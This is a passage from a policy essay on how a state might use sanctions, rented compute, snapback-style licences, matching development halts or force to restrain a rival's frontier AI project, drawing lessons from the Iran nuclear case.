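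For relief, Washington would rather offer rented computing power, which it can withdraw if the developer cheats, while the developer will prefer chips it can keep. Offering rented computing power in the early months, and chips only after a long record of compliance, might satisfy both.

A sender can lift sanctions more safely if they return automatically when the target cheats. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* describes the Iran deal's version of this, known as snapback. If a participant reported a serious violation, the earlier UN sanctions came back after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. France, Germany and Britain started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

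Russia and China say the procedure was invalid. In September 2026 they also vetoed an extension of the expert panel that monitors the sanctions, according to *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (The Times of Israel, 2026). Even when sanctions return automatically in law, governments still have to enforce them. Thirty days is also a long time near the end of an AI project. Monthly licences that lapse unless inspectors approve a renewal would work faster and not need a vote.

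Snapback protected only the countries that had lifted sanctions. When Washington left the deal in 2018, Iran had no comparable way to restore the relief it lost. An AI agreement could protect both sides by automatically ending the developer's training cap if Washington revoked the licences without a finding of cheating.

The sender could also accept the same limit on its own projects. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, so if only Chinese developers halted for six months, they would fall about 13 months behind. If American developers halted too, the gap would stay at about seven months. Matching limits would remove much of the disadvantage of complying, although Beijing might not want to agree to stay behind and might ask for chips as compensation. Washington would have to require its private developers to stop and let Chinese inspectors verify that they had.

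Barnett and Scher want governments to build an Off Switch, the means to monitor and stop frontier AI work everywhere, and eventually to use it. They list how to move from threats of sabotage to a verified agreement as an open research question, and suggest studying credible promises not to attack and ways to share AI's benefits. American politics is a more immediate obstacle to an agreement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, while Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development. Beijing would have to consider whether a limit that one president accepted would survive the next election.

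### When pressure has failed

A sender should decide before it acts what would count as failure and by what date. The clearest sign of failure is that the developer keeps adding compute and releasing models on schedule. Other signs are that the rival refuses to discuss inspections, demands more in return for talks, or moves the project to hidden or protected sites. Economic damage alone does not mean that the pressure is working, because a government can endure severe damage without changing its policy.

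Iran in late 2026 shows several of these signs. An American official told Reuters that economic pressure was devastating the country, yet Iran will not readmit inspectors while the war continues. Western officials cited intelligence that much of Iran's highly enriched uranium is probably deep inside a mountain. Iran also insists that Washington first meet seven conditions, but it has never published the full list, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. Because Iran has been under attack as well as sanctions, its refusal is weak evidence of how a country would respond to economic pressure alone.

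Pressure can also make a target more determined. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang found strong evidence of this in survey experiments, and weaker evidence that it arises from concern for honour, revenge and reputation. Rivalry among the target's politicians can have a similar effect. Alan Eyre, a former American negotiator, said that "everyone is scared of being the softest hardliner" among Iran's leaders.

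Washington and Tehran can prolong their stalemate because each thinks time is on its side. A state imposing sanctions over an AI project with a finish date does not have that option. If it is still waiting for the sanctions to work in month 15, it has in effect accepted the project. It has three choices before then.

The state can deliberately accept the project and use the remaining time to strengthen its computer security, improve its own AI and keep any controls that still slow the rival without too great a burden. This makes most sense if the evidence of danger is weak. If the rival is about to gain lasting dominance or lose control of its system, acceptance could be disastrous.

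The sender can bargain over mutual limits by offering the matching halt that it did not want to offer at the start. Its bargaining position weakens as the project advances. In the example, a new chip ban imposed after month nine would delay the project by less than two months, so a promise not to impose one would be worth little. Rented accounts would still be useful in a trade if the sender had not already closed them.

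The coercing state can instead consider force. The Iranian case gives little reason to expect clear success. A European official briefed by his country's intelligence agency told Reuters that the American campaign had "worsened the nuclear problem rather than solving it", though this is one anonymous judgement and American officials disagree. A large data centre is easier to hit than buried uranium, but hitting one in China would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country, and the developer might already have copied its model elsewhere.
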